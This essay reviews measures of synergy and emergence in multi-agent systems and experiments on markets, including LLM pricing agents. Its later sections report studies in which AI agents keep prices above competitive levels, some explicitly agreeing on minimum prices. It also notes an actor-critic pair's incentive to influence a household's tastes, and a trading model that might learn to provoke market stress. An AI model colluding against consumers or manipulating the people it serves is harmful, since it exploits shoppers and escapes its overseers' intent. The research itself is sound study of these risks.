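The standard example of synergy is the *exclusive-or*. Two agents each toss a fair coin, and the result is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. An observer who sees only one coin still has even odds of guessing the result, so each coin alone provides zero bits about it. Seeing both coins determines the result, which provides one bit. That bit is entirely synergy, because neither coin provides any of it alone.

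Most cases are less clear, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Suppose the two agents each delete their copy of the file half of the time, independently. The data is then lost a quarter of the time, so there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether it is lost, and each agent's action alone provides 0.31 bits of information about this. A common rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through another rule, which counts as synergy only the information about the result that could be revealed without revealing anything about either agent. This rule gives 0.31 bits of synergy for the same process.

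*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a measure of redundancy when researchers had not agreed on one, and they still haven't. Riedl and Rosas explain that some of the properties people want from such a measure contradict each other. An analyst should therefore try at least two measures and distrust a conclusion that only one of them supports.

### A test for larger groups

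The full division has so many parts that it becomes intractable for six or more agents. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, proposed a shortcut that needs only a macro variable $V$ (a summary computed from all the agents, such as their average) and the state $X_j$ of each agent:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{j} I(X_{j,t};V_{t+1}).$$

The first term measures how much information the macro variable provides about its own future. The sum adds up the information each agent separately provides about that future. If $\Psi$ is positive, the agents must carry some synergistic information.

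For example, ten agents might each choose coffee or tea every week. Each agent's choices might look random, while the number of coffee drinkers always stays even or always stays odd. Any one agent's choice this week is no help in predicting whether next week's number will be even, but knowing whether this week's number is even is enough to predict it, so the score is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

The shortcut has a serious blind spot. Suppose an analyst runs a marketplace many times, and in each run all ten agents are loyal to the same brand, which is A or B with equal probability. The brand predicts its own future perfectly, which is one bit. But each agent also reveals that bit, and the formula subtracts it ten times:

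$$\Psi = 1 - 10 = -9.$$

These agents have no synergy, but the score would be almost as low if they had some. Suppose the same agents also choose coffee or tea, as in the previous example, and the macro variable records both the brand and whether the number of coffee drinkers is even. The macro variable now provides two bits of information about its own future, and each agent still provides one. The score is $2 - 10 = -8$ even though one of the macro variable's two bits is pure synergy, so a negative score is inconclusive.

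*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back the information that all $n$ agents share, which the formula subtracts $n-1$ more times than it should. The correction adds 9 bits in each example, giving the correct scores of 0 and 1.

Sas and colleagues tested the correction on ten simulated birds. When the birds had no tendency to avoid each other, they circled in a rigid flock, and the correction raised their average score from −1.39 to 0.66. For schools of ten real fish, it raised the average from −0.01 to 0.98. These corrected scores are weaker evidence than a positive uncorrected score, because the researchers measured shared information as the smallest individual amount, which can overstate it and so add back too much.

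### Ten agents guessing a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

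When ten agents' guesses must add up to a target, agents that all think alike usually can't win. If the target is 203 and everyone guesses 20, the total is 200. If everyone then guesses 21, the total is 210, and the group can alternate between these totals forever. To reach 203, some agents have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting from the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a short biography, such as that of a quantum computing engineer who loves classical music. The third prompt added instructions to think about what the others might guess and to adjust one's own guesses "to complement the group", so any complementary roles that appeared were not entirely spontaneous.

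Riedl defined an agent's state as the difference between its guess and an equal share of the target, and the macro variable as the group's total error. Both were sorted into high and low values.

#### The shuffle tests

A score has to be compared with what the same data would give without coordination, so Riedl scrambled the records in two ways and recomputed the scores. Swapping guesses among the agents within a round keeps the total but destroys any lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing low. Rearranging short blocks of rounds keeps each guess with the agent who made it, but breaks the longer sequence in which agents react to earlier results. If the real score is higher than nearly all the scrambled ones, the feature that the scrambling destroyed probably contributed to it.

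The table shows the main results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance were at work. Pairwise synergy is the information about both agents' next guesses that can be obtained only by considering their current guesses together.

| | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above its shuffled level | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
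| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses help predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The evidence from the practical criterion is weaker than it appears from the p-values. Only about 3.5 percent of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. The result is significant because Riedl pooled 600 groups, whose scores were typically slightly above the shuffled level (a median difference of about 0.07).

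Agents with personas differed more consistently from one another than agents without them, and the instruction to think about others increased this further. The agents' guesses helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. Even then, a third agent's guess added no information beyond that from the best pair, so the groups seem to have coordinated through a shared response to the feedback rather than through anything more complex.

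#### Alignment and complementarity

Riedl also examined whether synergy helped groups win. Successful groups stop playing early and so have less time to develop any pattern, so Riedl used only the first ten rounds and adjusted for groups that had already finished. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups with more of both did better, and each strengthened the other's effect by about 27 percent.

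This makes sense in the guessing game, because agents with only redundancy all move together and overshoot, while agents with only synergy may differ from one another without getting closer to the target.

The evidence is still modest. The three prompts did not produce significantly different success rates, and the estimated benefit of the third prompt through increased synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Results from other models are also mixed. Groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60 to 75 percent of their games, more than groups on the other three models Riedl added, but showed no emergence on the practical criterion (pooled p = 0.66). A different test of the same criterion did find emergence with two of the three prompts.

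### What else can produce a positive score

Short records make unrelated things look related. With $N$ observations of two unrelated variables that have $a$ and $b$ possible values, the estimated mutual information is too high by roughly

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

bits. After 20 rounds, two unrelated yes-or-no variables seem to share 0.04 bits. Two pairs of such variables, which have four possible values each, seem to share 0.32 bits, and measuring pairwise synergy requires estimates of this kind. In the practical criterion, the bias lowers the score instead, because it inflates ten subtracted terms and only one added term. Riedl limited the problem by using just two categories, smoothing the counts and subtracting the typical score of shuffled data, which contains much the same bias.

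Common feedback is a harder problem. All ten agents receive "too high" at the same moment, so they lower their guesses together even if none of them considers the others. To remove this effect, Riedl subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that follow the recommended search and ignore everyone else. When guesses were sorted into three categories instead of two, pairwise synergy then remained only with the think-about-others prompt (p = 0.025). Subtracting a straight-line trend over time gave the opposite result, with pairwise synergy significant for the plain and persona prompts but not for the think-about-others prompt (p = 0.99). Riedl considers the simple programs the stricter comparison and attributes the other result to sparse data. That is plausible, but an analyst should choose the comparison before seeing which one gives the better answer.

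A positive score doesn't even show that the agents interact. Suppose each of ten agents is loyal to either coffee or tea, at random and independently of the rest, and never changes. If the macro variable is the number of coffee drinkers, it reveals 2.71 bits about its own future, while each agent reveals only about 0.08. The score is

$$2.71 - 0.77 = 1.94,$$

even though nothing ever happens between these agents. The synergy arises because a total depends on ten things at once. An analyst could expose this by assembling artificial groups from agents in different runs, which would score just as high.

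For the same agents, the score depends heavily on the choice of macro variable. Whether the number of coffee drinkers is even would score 1 bit, and the first agent's drink would score 0. The analyst should use the outcome chosen at the start of the analysis, such as the average price, instead of searching for a variable that scores well.

Synergy also does not show causation. Rosas and colleagues call a variable that passes their test "causally emergent", but for observational data they mean only that it helps with prediction. Suppose a seller has already decided whether to hold a sale tomorrow, and today it sends out coupons. If there will be a sale, it picks at random between sending coupons to both of two agents and sending none. If there won't be, it sends a coupon to one of the two, picked at random. Each agent buys if it gets a coupon and not otherwise. Someone who sees what both agents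 do can predict tomorrow's price exactly, but seeing only one of them does not help, as in the exclusive-or. Yet stopping one of the purchases would not change the price. Riedl and Rosas advise researchers who want to make causal claims to randomise something, as Riedl did with the prompts.

A system can show synergy and still be separable into agent behaviour and interaction structure. Each agent in Riedl's game saw only its own instructions, its own past guesses and the group's results. An analyst could measure how a single agent responds to such inputs, then simulate the group by sampling from those responses. If the simulated groups showed the same synergy as the real ones, the agents' response functions and the interaction structure, studied separately, would account for the whole effect.

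### Should "emergence" mean synergy?

Riedl and Rosas would call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They complain that researchers use the word for improved performance, coordination and almost any surprising ability, so nobody can compare or properly dispute the claims. Even "integration" can mean that agents all do the same thing or that they do different things that fit together. Information decomposition distinguishes the two, classing the first as redundancy and the second as synergy.

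They answer the objection that the full calculation is too demanding by saying that researchers can keep their simpler measures and use the decomposition to understand what these capture. They also don't claim that a single test is conclusive. In their guidelines, they ask researchers to state their choice of agents, target, timescale and redundancy measure, and to report what happens when these change.

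The proposed definition leaves out too much, although a stricter standard of evidence would certainly help. Riedl and Rosas accept that perfectly synchronised agents can provide only redundant information. If ten thousand shopping agents all settled on one brand of coffee and stuck to it, this would not count as emergence, although it is the kind of group behaviour that people worry about most. Yet the ten loyal coffee and tea drinkers would count, even though they ignore one another. The fish also had no detectable emergence until Sas and colleagues applied a correction, which is a problem for the view that a school of fish is an obvious case.

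The definition also differs from the older philosophical ones. Rosas and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their theory concerns prediction rather than explanation and doesn't fit the usual definitions of weak emergence. "Synergy" is already a precise word for what the tests measure, so it seems better to use it and reserve "emergence" for its broader meaning, as long as authors say which sense of "emergence" they intend.

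### Stronger causes at a larger scale

An older theory by Erik Hoel, also called causal emergence, compares descriptions of the same system at different scales. According to *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023), causal emergence in this sense occurs when a coarse description has stronger causal effects than a detailed one. To measure the strength of these effects, called *effective information*, the analyst sets the system to each possible state equally often and computes the mutual information between that state and the next.

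Suppose a household buys one of three coffees or a tea every week. If it bought coffee last week, it picks one of the three coffees at random this week. If it bought tea, it buys tea again. With all four products as states, the effective information is $2 - 0.75\log_2 3 = 0.81$ bits. If the description records only "coffee" or "tea", each state always leads to itself, and the effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the causal relationships are stronger in the coarse description.

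The gain comes entirely from setting the states equally often. If households buy all four products equally often, they buy coffee three quarters of the time. At those frequencies, the coarse description also provides 0.81 bits, so the gain disappears. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) attributes the general version of this criticism to Scott Aaronson, and replies that some individual transitions still have stronger causes at the larger scale. In *Consilience in Causation* (2025), Comolatti and Hoel examine over a dozen measures of causation and argue that larger scales can strengthen causes by reducing uncertainty.

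*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports Dewhurst's philosophical objection that the theory identifies better explanations rather than new causal powers. It also notes that there is no empirical reason to favour equal frequencies. A better explanation may be enough for someone who only wants to predict total coffee sales, since they lose nothing by ignoring which coffee each household picked.

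### When a simple model of the whole is valid

*Causal abstraction* turns this idea into a test. An analyst has a detailed model of the agents and a simple model of the whole, along with rules for translating between them. The simple model is valid if two routes always lead to the same answer. One is to change something about the agents, run the detailed model and summarise the result. The other is to translate the change into the terms of the simple model and run that instead. In symbols,

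$$P_{\text{agents}}\big(\tau(\text{result}) \mid \text{change } y\big) = P_{\text{whole}}\big(\text{result} \mid \text{change } \omega(y)\big),$$

where $\tau$ summarises results and $\omega$ translates changes. The two models must also agree when nothing changes.

The average threshold, though a natural summary of Granovetter's crowd, is not enough to predict the number of rioters. Replacing the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2 leaves one rioter, while replacing the person with threshold 98 by someone with threshold 99 raises the average by the same amount but leaves 98. A formula based only on the average must give the same prediction in both cases, so it cannot be right about both. A model that keeps the whole distribution of thresholds passes the test, as long as everyone watches everyone else.

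Unlike the synergy scores, this test examines the effects of interventions. Its result also applies to a clearly defined range of interventions, because a simple model can be valid for some changes and not others.

### When a group counts as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses causal abstraction to decide whether a group is a *collective agent*. It defines agency by behaviour alone: part of a system counts as an agent if it responds rationally to some goal, for instance by choosing the best available action whatever the rest of the system does. A group is a collective agent if a simple model that treats it as a single agent of this kind is valid.

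Anything behaves like an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so the researchers also define *non-trivial* agents, whose behaviour must change in at least some circumstances. They prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member would change its own policy in response to changes elsewhere in the system, provided that the simple model preserves everything the group's decision directly depends on.

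#### Actor and critic

Their main example is a common design for learning systems, in which an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor is trained to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, while the critic is trained only to predict accurately. In a shopping version, the actor would choose a coffee and the critic would predict how the household will rate it.

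Neither the actor nor the critic aims to please the household. But if the household's taste changes, an accurate critic changes its predictions and the actor changes its choice. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version with a single decision, the pair responds to such changes exactly as one agent maximising the reward would. This matters for safety because such an agent may have an incentive to influence the household's taste, while a standard analysis of the actor and the critic separately finds no such incentive in either.

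The single-agent model covers changes to the coffees or to the household's taste. It has no separate critic, so predicting what happens when the critic breaks or is tampered with still requires the detailed model.

#### Shared goals are not enough

Agents with the same goal do not automatically form a collective agent, as an example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the single-agent model is not valid for the pair. It becomes valid if each agent expects the other to adapt to its choice. Whether a group with a shared goal acts as one agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about each other.

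#### Three voting rules

The researchers also measured how closely a group resembles an agent. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country should pollute. A citizen's utility is

$$U = aq - bq^2 - dQ^2,$$

where $q$ is the country's pollution, $Q$ is the total for all five countries, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary between citizens. The simple model treats each country as a single agent with a utility of the same form.

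Jørgensen and colleagues then lowered citizens' $a$ by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate them into changes in the countries' utilities, and tested its predictions on 500 new ones. They compared these predictions with a forecast that pollution would stay at its level from before the change. The errors in the table are sums over the five countries.

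| Voting rule | Error assuming no change | Error with countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.25 | 0.06 | −95% |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.14 | −89% |
| Random dictator | 4.65 | 5.08 | +9% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. That total has the same form as the utility in the simple model, so the model had to be valid here. The remaining error comes from the training. The result for median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country choosing its median citizen's preferred level would behave so much like one agent.

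With a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for each country. The single-agent model did worse than assuming no change. In any one draw, the country acts like an agent, its dictator, but the next draw may put someone with different preferences in charge. The model and the no-change assumption both have large errors because nobody can predict the draw, so part of the model's failure is due to luck.

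The citizens and their preferences were drawn in the same way for all three rules, so the rules determined whether a country behaved like an agent. Collective agency therefore depends partly on the structure of interactions, and a designer might be able to prevent it without changing the agents.

An analyst could try the same test on two pricing agents that match each other's increases. The analyst would raise both sellers' costs by various amounts and compare the resulting prices with those a single owner of both shops would choose. However, the models of Jørgensen and colleagues describe agents that have already settled into stable strategies. The framework doesn't yet cover agents that keep learning from each other, which may cycle through strategies without settling.

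## Markets: how much is the trader and how much the rules

In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a market with programs that named prices at random, and it worked almost as well as a market full of people. Their experiment suggests that market prices don't depend mainly on how the traders think, although they seem to when two sellers' agents match each other's price increases.

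### Traders with zero intelligence

The market was a *double auction*, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asks whenever they like. Each new bid must beat the highest one so far, each new ask must undercut the lowest, and a trade happens as soon as a bid and an ask meet.

Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the random traders came out of a university course on program trading. The students had written trading programs and wanted their teachers to enter one too. The teachers' program was one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and what the item was worth to it. Economic theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, where supply meets demand. The prices were close to that range, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug.

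Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes an experiment that compared three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand, with 12 traders in each market. The experiment measured *allocative efficiency*, the gains from trade that a market achieves as a share of the gains possible. Business students and random traders that could not trade at a loss both achieved close to 99 percent. Random traders that could trade at a loss achieved no more than about 90 percent, and their prices never settled.

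*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example in which avoiding losses isn't enough to maximise the total gain from trade. Five buyers value a bag of coffee at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and five sellers can each supply one at costs of $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The total gain is largest when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, which yields $24 − $9 = $15. If the $10 buyer instead trades with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $7 seller, and so on, nobody loses money, but the total gain is only $5.

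Random bidding makes such pairings unlikely. The $10 buyer bids more than $5 half of the time, the $6 buyer does so a sixth of the time, and the $4 buyer never does. Since only the highest bid and the lowest ask count, the traders with the most to gain tend to trade with each other first and then leave. Most of the remaining mistakes cost little. If the $4 buyer takes the $6 buyer's place, the total gain falls from $15 to $13.

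Random traders are also useful for testing rules, because they can't change their strategy when the rules change. Ladley describes several such experiments. Gode and Sunder found that collecting all bids and asks before matching them made the market more efficient, though the market took longer to find the price. Other researchers found that prices became less volatile when the exchange could store more unfilled orders. The traders were the same in each comparison, so the rules must have caused these changes.

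### What random traders leave out

An efficient market can still have the wrong price. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among random traders can be far from the theoretical price. Suppose every buyer values a bag of coffee at $10, every seller has a cost of $5, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to about $5. But random sellers always ask for at least $5 and usually much more, so trades take place at prices scattered between $5 and $10. Each trade still produces a total gain of $5, so the market can be perfectly efficient while buyers overpay. Cliff and Bruten gave the traders a very simple form of learning, which brought the results much closer to those of human traders.

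Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that random traders' prices do not converge. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that learned from experience which offers others would accept. Random traders' prices tend to narrow within a period, as those with the most to gain finish trading and leave, but they scatter again at the start of the next one.

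Researchers also disagree about whether the ban on losses belongs to the market or to the trader. Gode and Sunder considered it part of the market's discipline, because traders who make losses can't settle their accounts. Gjerstad and Shachat object that an exchange can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but has no information about what the goods are worth to her. On their view, the trader is the one who refuses a bad deal, so the gap between the two kinds of random trader measures the effect of a little rationality in the trader. Tubaro likewise concludes that the random traders barred from making losses have more than zero intelligence.

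This seems right for people, but for AI agents it depends on the software. If a household sets a $12 limit and the payment tool rejects anything higher, the limit is part of the interaction structure and holds whichever model does the shopping. If the limit is only a sentence in the prompt, it is part of the agent, and someone has to measure how reliably the agent obeys it.

### One round of price competition

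Learning can matter much more when a few sellers post prices and compete again the next day. Suppose two sellers buy coffee at $10 a bag. A hundred shoppers will each pay up to $14 for a bag, and they buy from the cheaper seller or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge $14, each earns $50 \times 4 = 200$ dollars. A seller that cuts its price to $13.90 gets all the shoppers and earns $390, while its rival earns nothing. The rival then has the same reason to undercut, and the cuts continue until the price is barely above $10. Economists call this *Bertrand competition*.

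In a repeated game, the temptation to undercut may be weaker. Suppose each seller would answer any cut by selling at cost forever, and a dollar tomorrow is worth $\delta$ dollars to it today. Keeping the price at $14 is then worth

$$200 + 200\delta + 200\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{200}{1-\delta},$$

which is more than the one-off $390 if $\delta$ is above about 0.49. A single impatient seller can therefore bring down a high price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models sellers that differ in patience and in their access to data.

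Most experiments use a milder version in which shoppers have different tastes, so the cheapest seller gets more customers but not all of them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses this version with four sellers, each with a cost of 1. The competitive price is 1.33, which gives each seller a profit of 0.08 per round. A monopolist owning all four would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. If one seller cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, its profit rises to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08.

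### From Q-learning to language models

The modern debate about pricing algorithms began with a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who had pairs of programs set prices by *Q-learning*. Such a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation, such as after each combination of last round's prices. When it charges price $p$ in situation $s$ and earns a profit of $\pi$, it updates the score:

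$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $s'$ is the next situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest score and occasionally tries another.

The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, then both raised their prices again. Checking for this punishment matters because, as Lee notes, later studies found that programs can also get stuck at high prices simply because they stopped exploring too soon.

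Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, point out that Q-learning needs long and costly training and that rivals can easily exploit it, which made many people doubt its practical relevance. Language models don't have these problems. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents set prices and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or price wars, and the agents didn't know that their competitor was a program. They still quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

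Two prompts that differed in only a few lines both led to high prices. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were higher with the long-run profit prompt, and profits were close to a monopolist's.

To find out why the agents set high prices, Fish and colleagues replayed the game from a saved state, replacing an agent's written reasoning with reasoning from another run about the need to avoid price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, which shows that such reasoning was one cause of the high prices.

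### Agents, likeness or displayed prices

Anthropic's pricing experiment of August 2026 used larger groups, with three to eight agents in a Bertrand game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each sought its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

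Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity, but these agents may keep prices high against almost any rival, or the board may have made it easy to do so. Identical prices don't prove collusion, because sellers who compete down to the wholesale price also charge the same. Anthropic reports neither the number of runs nor a version of the game without the board. Telling the explanations apart would take a crossed design with different agents, mixed groups and hidden prices. Other researchers have since tried each of these in similar markets.

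#### Different agents in the same market

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning algorithms against one another in a market where the cheapest seller takes all the customers. The algorithms had access to their rival's price, although some learned only from their own profit. Of the 21 pairings that did not involve an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. UCB was the main exception, and two copies of it stayed close to the highest allowed price.

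Pairs of language-model agents that saw the full record of both sellers' prices kept prices high in the same kind of market, and consumers got only 15 percent of the available gains. Most other algorithms competed on price under the same conditions, so the market's rules and visible prices are not enough on their own to produce high prices.

Lee found large differences between language models too. In groups of four sellers running on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually earned close to the monopoly profit, while DeepSeek Flash was much more competitive. GPT-5 nano's prices rose so high that shoppers stopped buying. Lee used the cheapest model from each provider and kept reasoning to a minimum, so larger models may behave differently.

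#### Mixed groups

If likeness were the main cause, mixing the models should lower prices. Lee tested this in 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and measured the average profit $\bar\pi$ on a scale from competitive profit to monopoly profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}} - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}.$$

The table shows the average results of eight combinations over the last 50 rounds.

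| Sellers | Profit index $\Delta$ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Mixed groups averaged 0.31 across all combinations and single-model groups 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the group with one of each model was clearly less profitable than the groups it was drawn from, and after correcting for seven comparisons, even that result depends on which statistical test is used. So similarity between the agents doesn't seem to be the main cause, and it can even work against cooperation. When Anthropic's agents could talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected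 at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

Which models took part mattered more than how many there were. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds. After that, when a rival undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 percent. Prices stayed at whatever level they had reached by then, which tended to be higher in groups with two Gemini sellers.

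You can learn a model's opening price by querying it once with no rivals present. The final price also depends on how the other agents react during the first 30 rounds, so predicting it requires either a response function that includes rivals' prices or a simulation of the group.

The seller that kept the price up also did not make the most profit. In the groups with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less on average and earned considerably more. A regulator who assumed that the most profitable seller was keeping the price up would therefore identify the wrong one.

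#### Hidden prices

Bichler and colleagues also changed what the agents could see. They started with pairs of agents that saw the full price history and charged about as much as a monopolist. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and so did replacing the history with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further. Having the agent name a range of prices with probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Each version had only five runs, and their results varied widely, so "halved" is a rough figure.

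The agents' written notes changed in the same way. With full histories and visible prices, the agents discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes. That share fell to 3 to 6 percent with summaries and hidden prices, and most notes were then about which prices had sold well.

The two changes are made at different levels. The marketplace decides whether sellers can see each other's prices, while each seller decides how to summarise the past for its own agent. Hiding prices from sellers is harder than it looks, because shoppers have to see the prices and a seller's agent can visit the shop as a shopper.

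Hiding prices may also do less to keep prices down when the sellers differ. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw everything with one that couldn't see its rival's price. The second agent worked out from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, because the first kept returning to a high price. The market price averaged 0.26 in the last 100 rounds, compared with 0.36 when both agents could see everything and about 0.11 under competition. Each version was run only once, so the exact figures mean little.

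High prices in these experiments seem to require both an agent inclined to think about its rival and a market where it can see what the rival is doing, which is an interaction between agents and structure.

The market may still be separable. For agents that saw only summaries of their own results, Bichler and colleagues built a surrogate that scores each price $k$ roughly as

$$S_k = v_k - \beta\,(k-m)_+,$$

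where $v_k$ is the recent profit at that price, $m$ is the price the agent has lately charged most, and the last term penalises only prices above $m$. The surrogate mixes these scores with the agent's previous habits. When the researchers put it in the agent's place against the same opponents, it came closer to the agent's final prices than any alternative they tried. They have no such surrogate for the agents that reason about their rivals, which are the ones that keep prices high.

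Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Testing the software at only one station in a pair would therefore have missed this effect.

### Crashes faster than people

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the start of the crash to an investment fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

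This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same fund had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of the same size that also took price into account. The fall in the futures market ended after an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading for five seconds.

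Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records that identified the account behind every trade in these futures. They found that high-frequency traders followed much the same trading pattern when prices collapsed as on the three previous days. Their response functions may have stayed the same while their situation changed. Someone who had studied these traders on a quiet day could have described them accurately without foreseeing that they would take part in a crash.

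Records like these show who traded with whom, in what order, and what everyone held afterwards, but only a replay of the whole market could show how the price would have moved without the fund's program.

Shorter events are even harder to trace. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) counts 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011 that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent. The paper explains these events with a model in which many programs share a few strategies and so crowd onto the same side of the market.

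But their data did not identify traders, so they inferred the crowding from prices. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed the rules instead. US regulations protected only the best price on each exchange, and one type of order let a trader sweep through many worse prices at once. A single large order could therefore cause a spike without any crowd. Account-level records could settle the question for a given event by showing whether one trader or many had pushed the price.

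Whatever the cause, nobody can step in during an event that is over in a second. Only rules already in place, such as an automatic pause, can stop it.

### AI agents that trade and shop

Trading programs may also learn to avoid competing. Fish and colleagues cite work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, who found that speculators using Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The programs may learn to punish a rival that trades too aggressively, or they may all stop trading aggressively after early bad luck because they share a flaw in how they learn. Mixing programs with different learning methods would be a good way to tell these explanations apart, since it should mainly disrupt the effect of the shared flaw.

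The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025), in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, warned that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also warned that an individual trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee described both as possibilities and did not claim to have observed either.

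In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect shopping agents to make it far easier to search, compare and negotiate. They also think everyone may have good reason to use an agent even if the result is worse overall, for example because agents flood sellers with requests or sellers respond by making prices harder to compare.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study such effects. Agents acting for customers searched for businesses, whose agents replied with proposals. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but they did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

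Agents can favour the first proposal only if the marketplace delivers proposals one at a time, so this bias depends on the market's rules as well as on the agents. An analyst could show a single agent the same set of proposals in many different orders. This would reveal whether the agent prefers whatever is at the top of the list or stops waiting once it has an acceptable offer.

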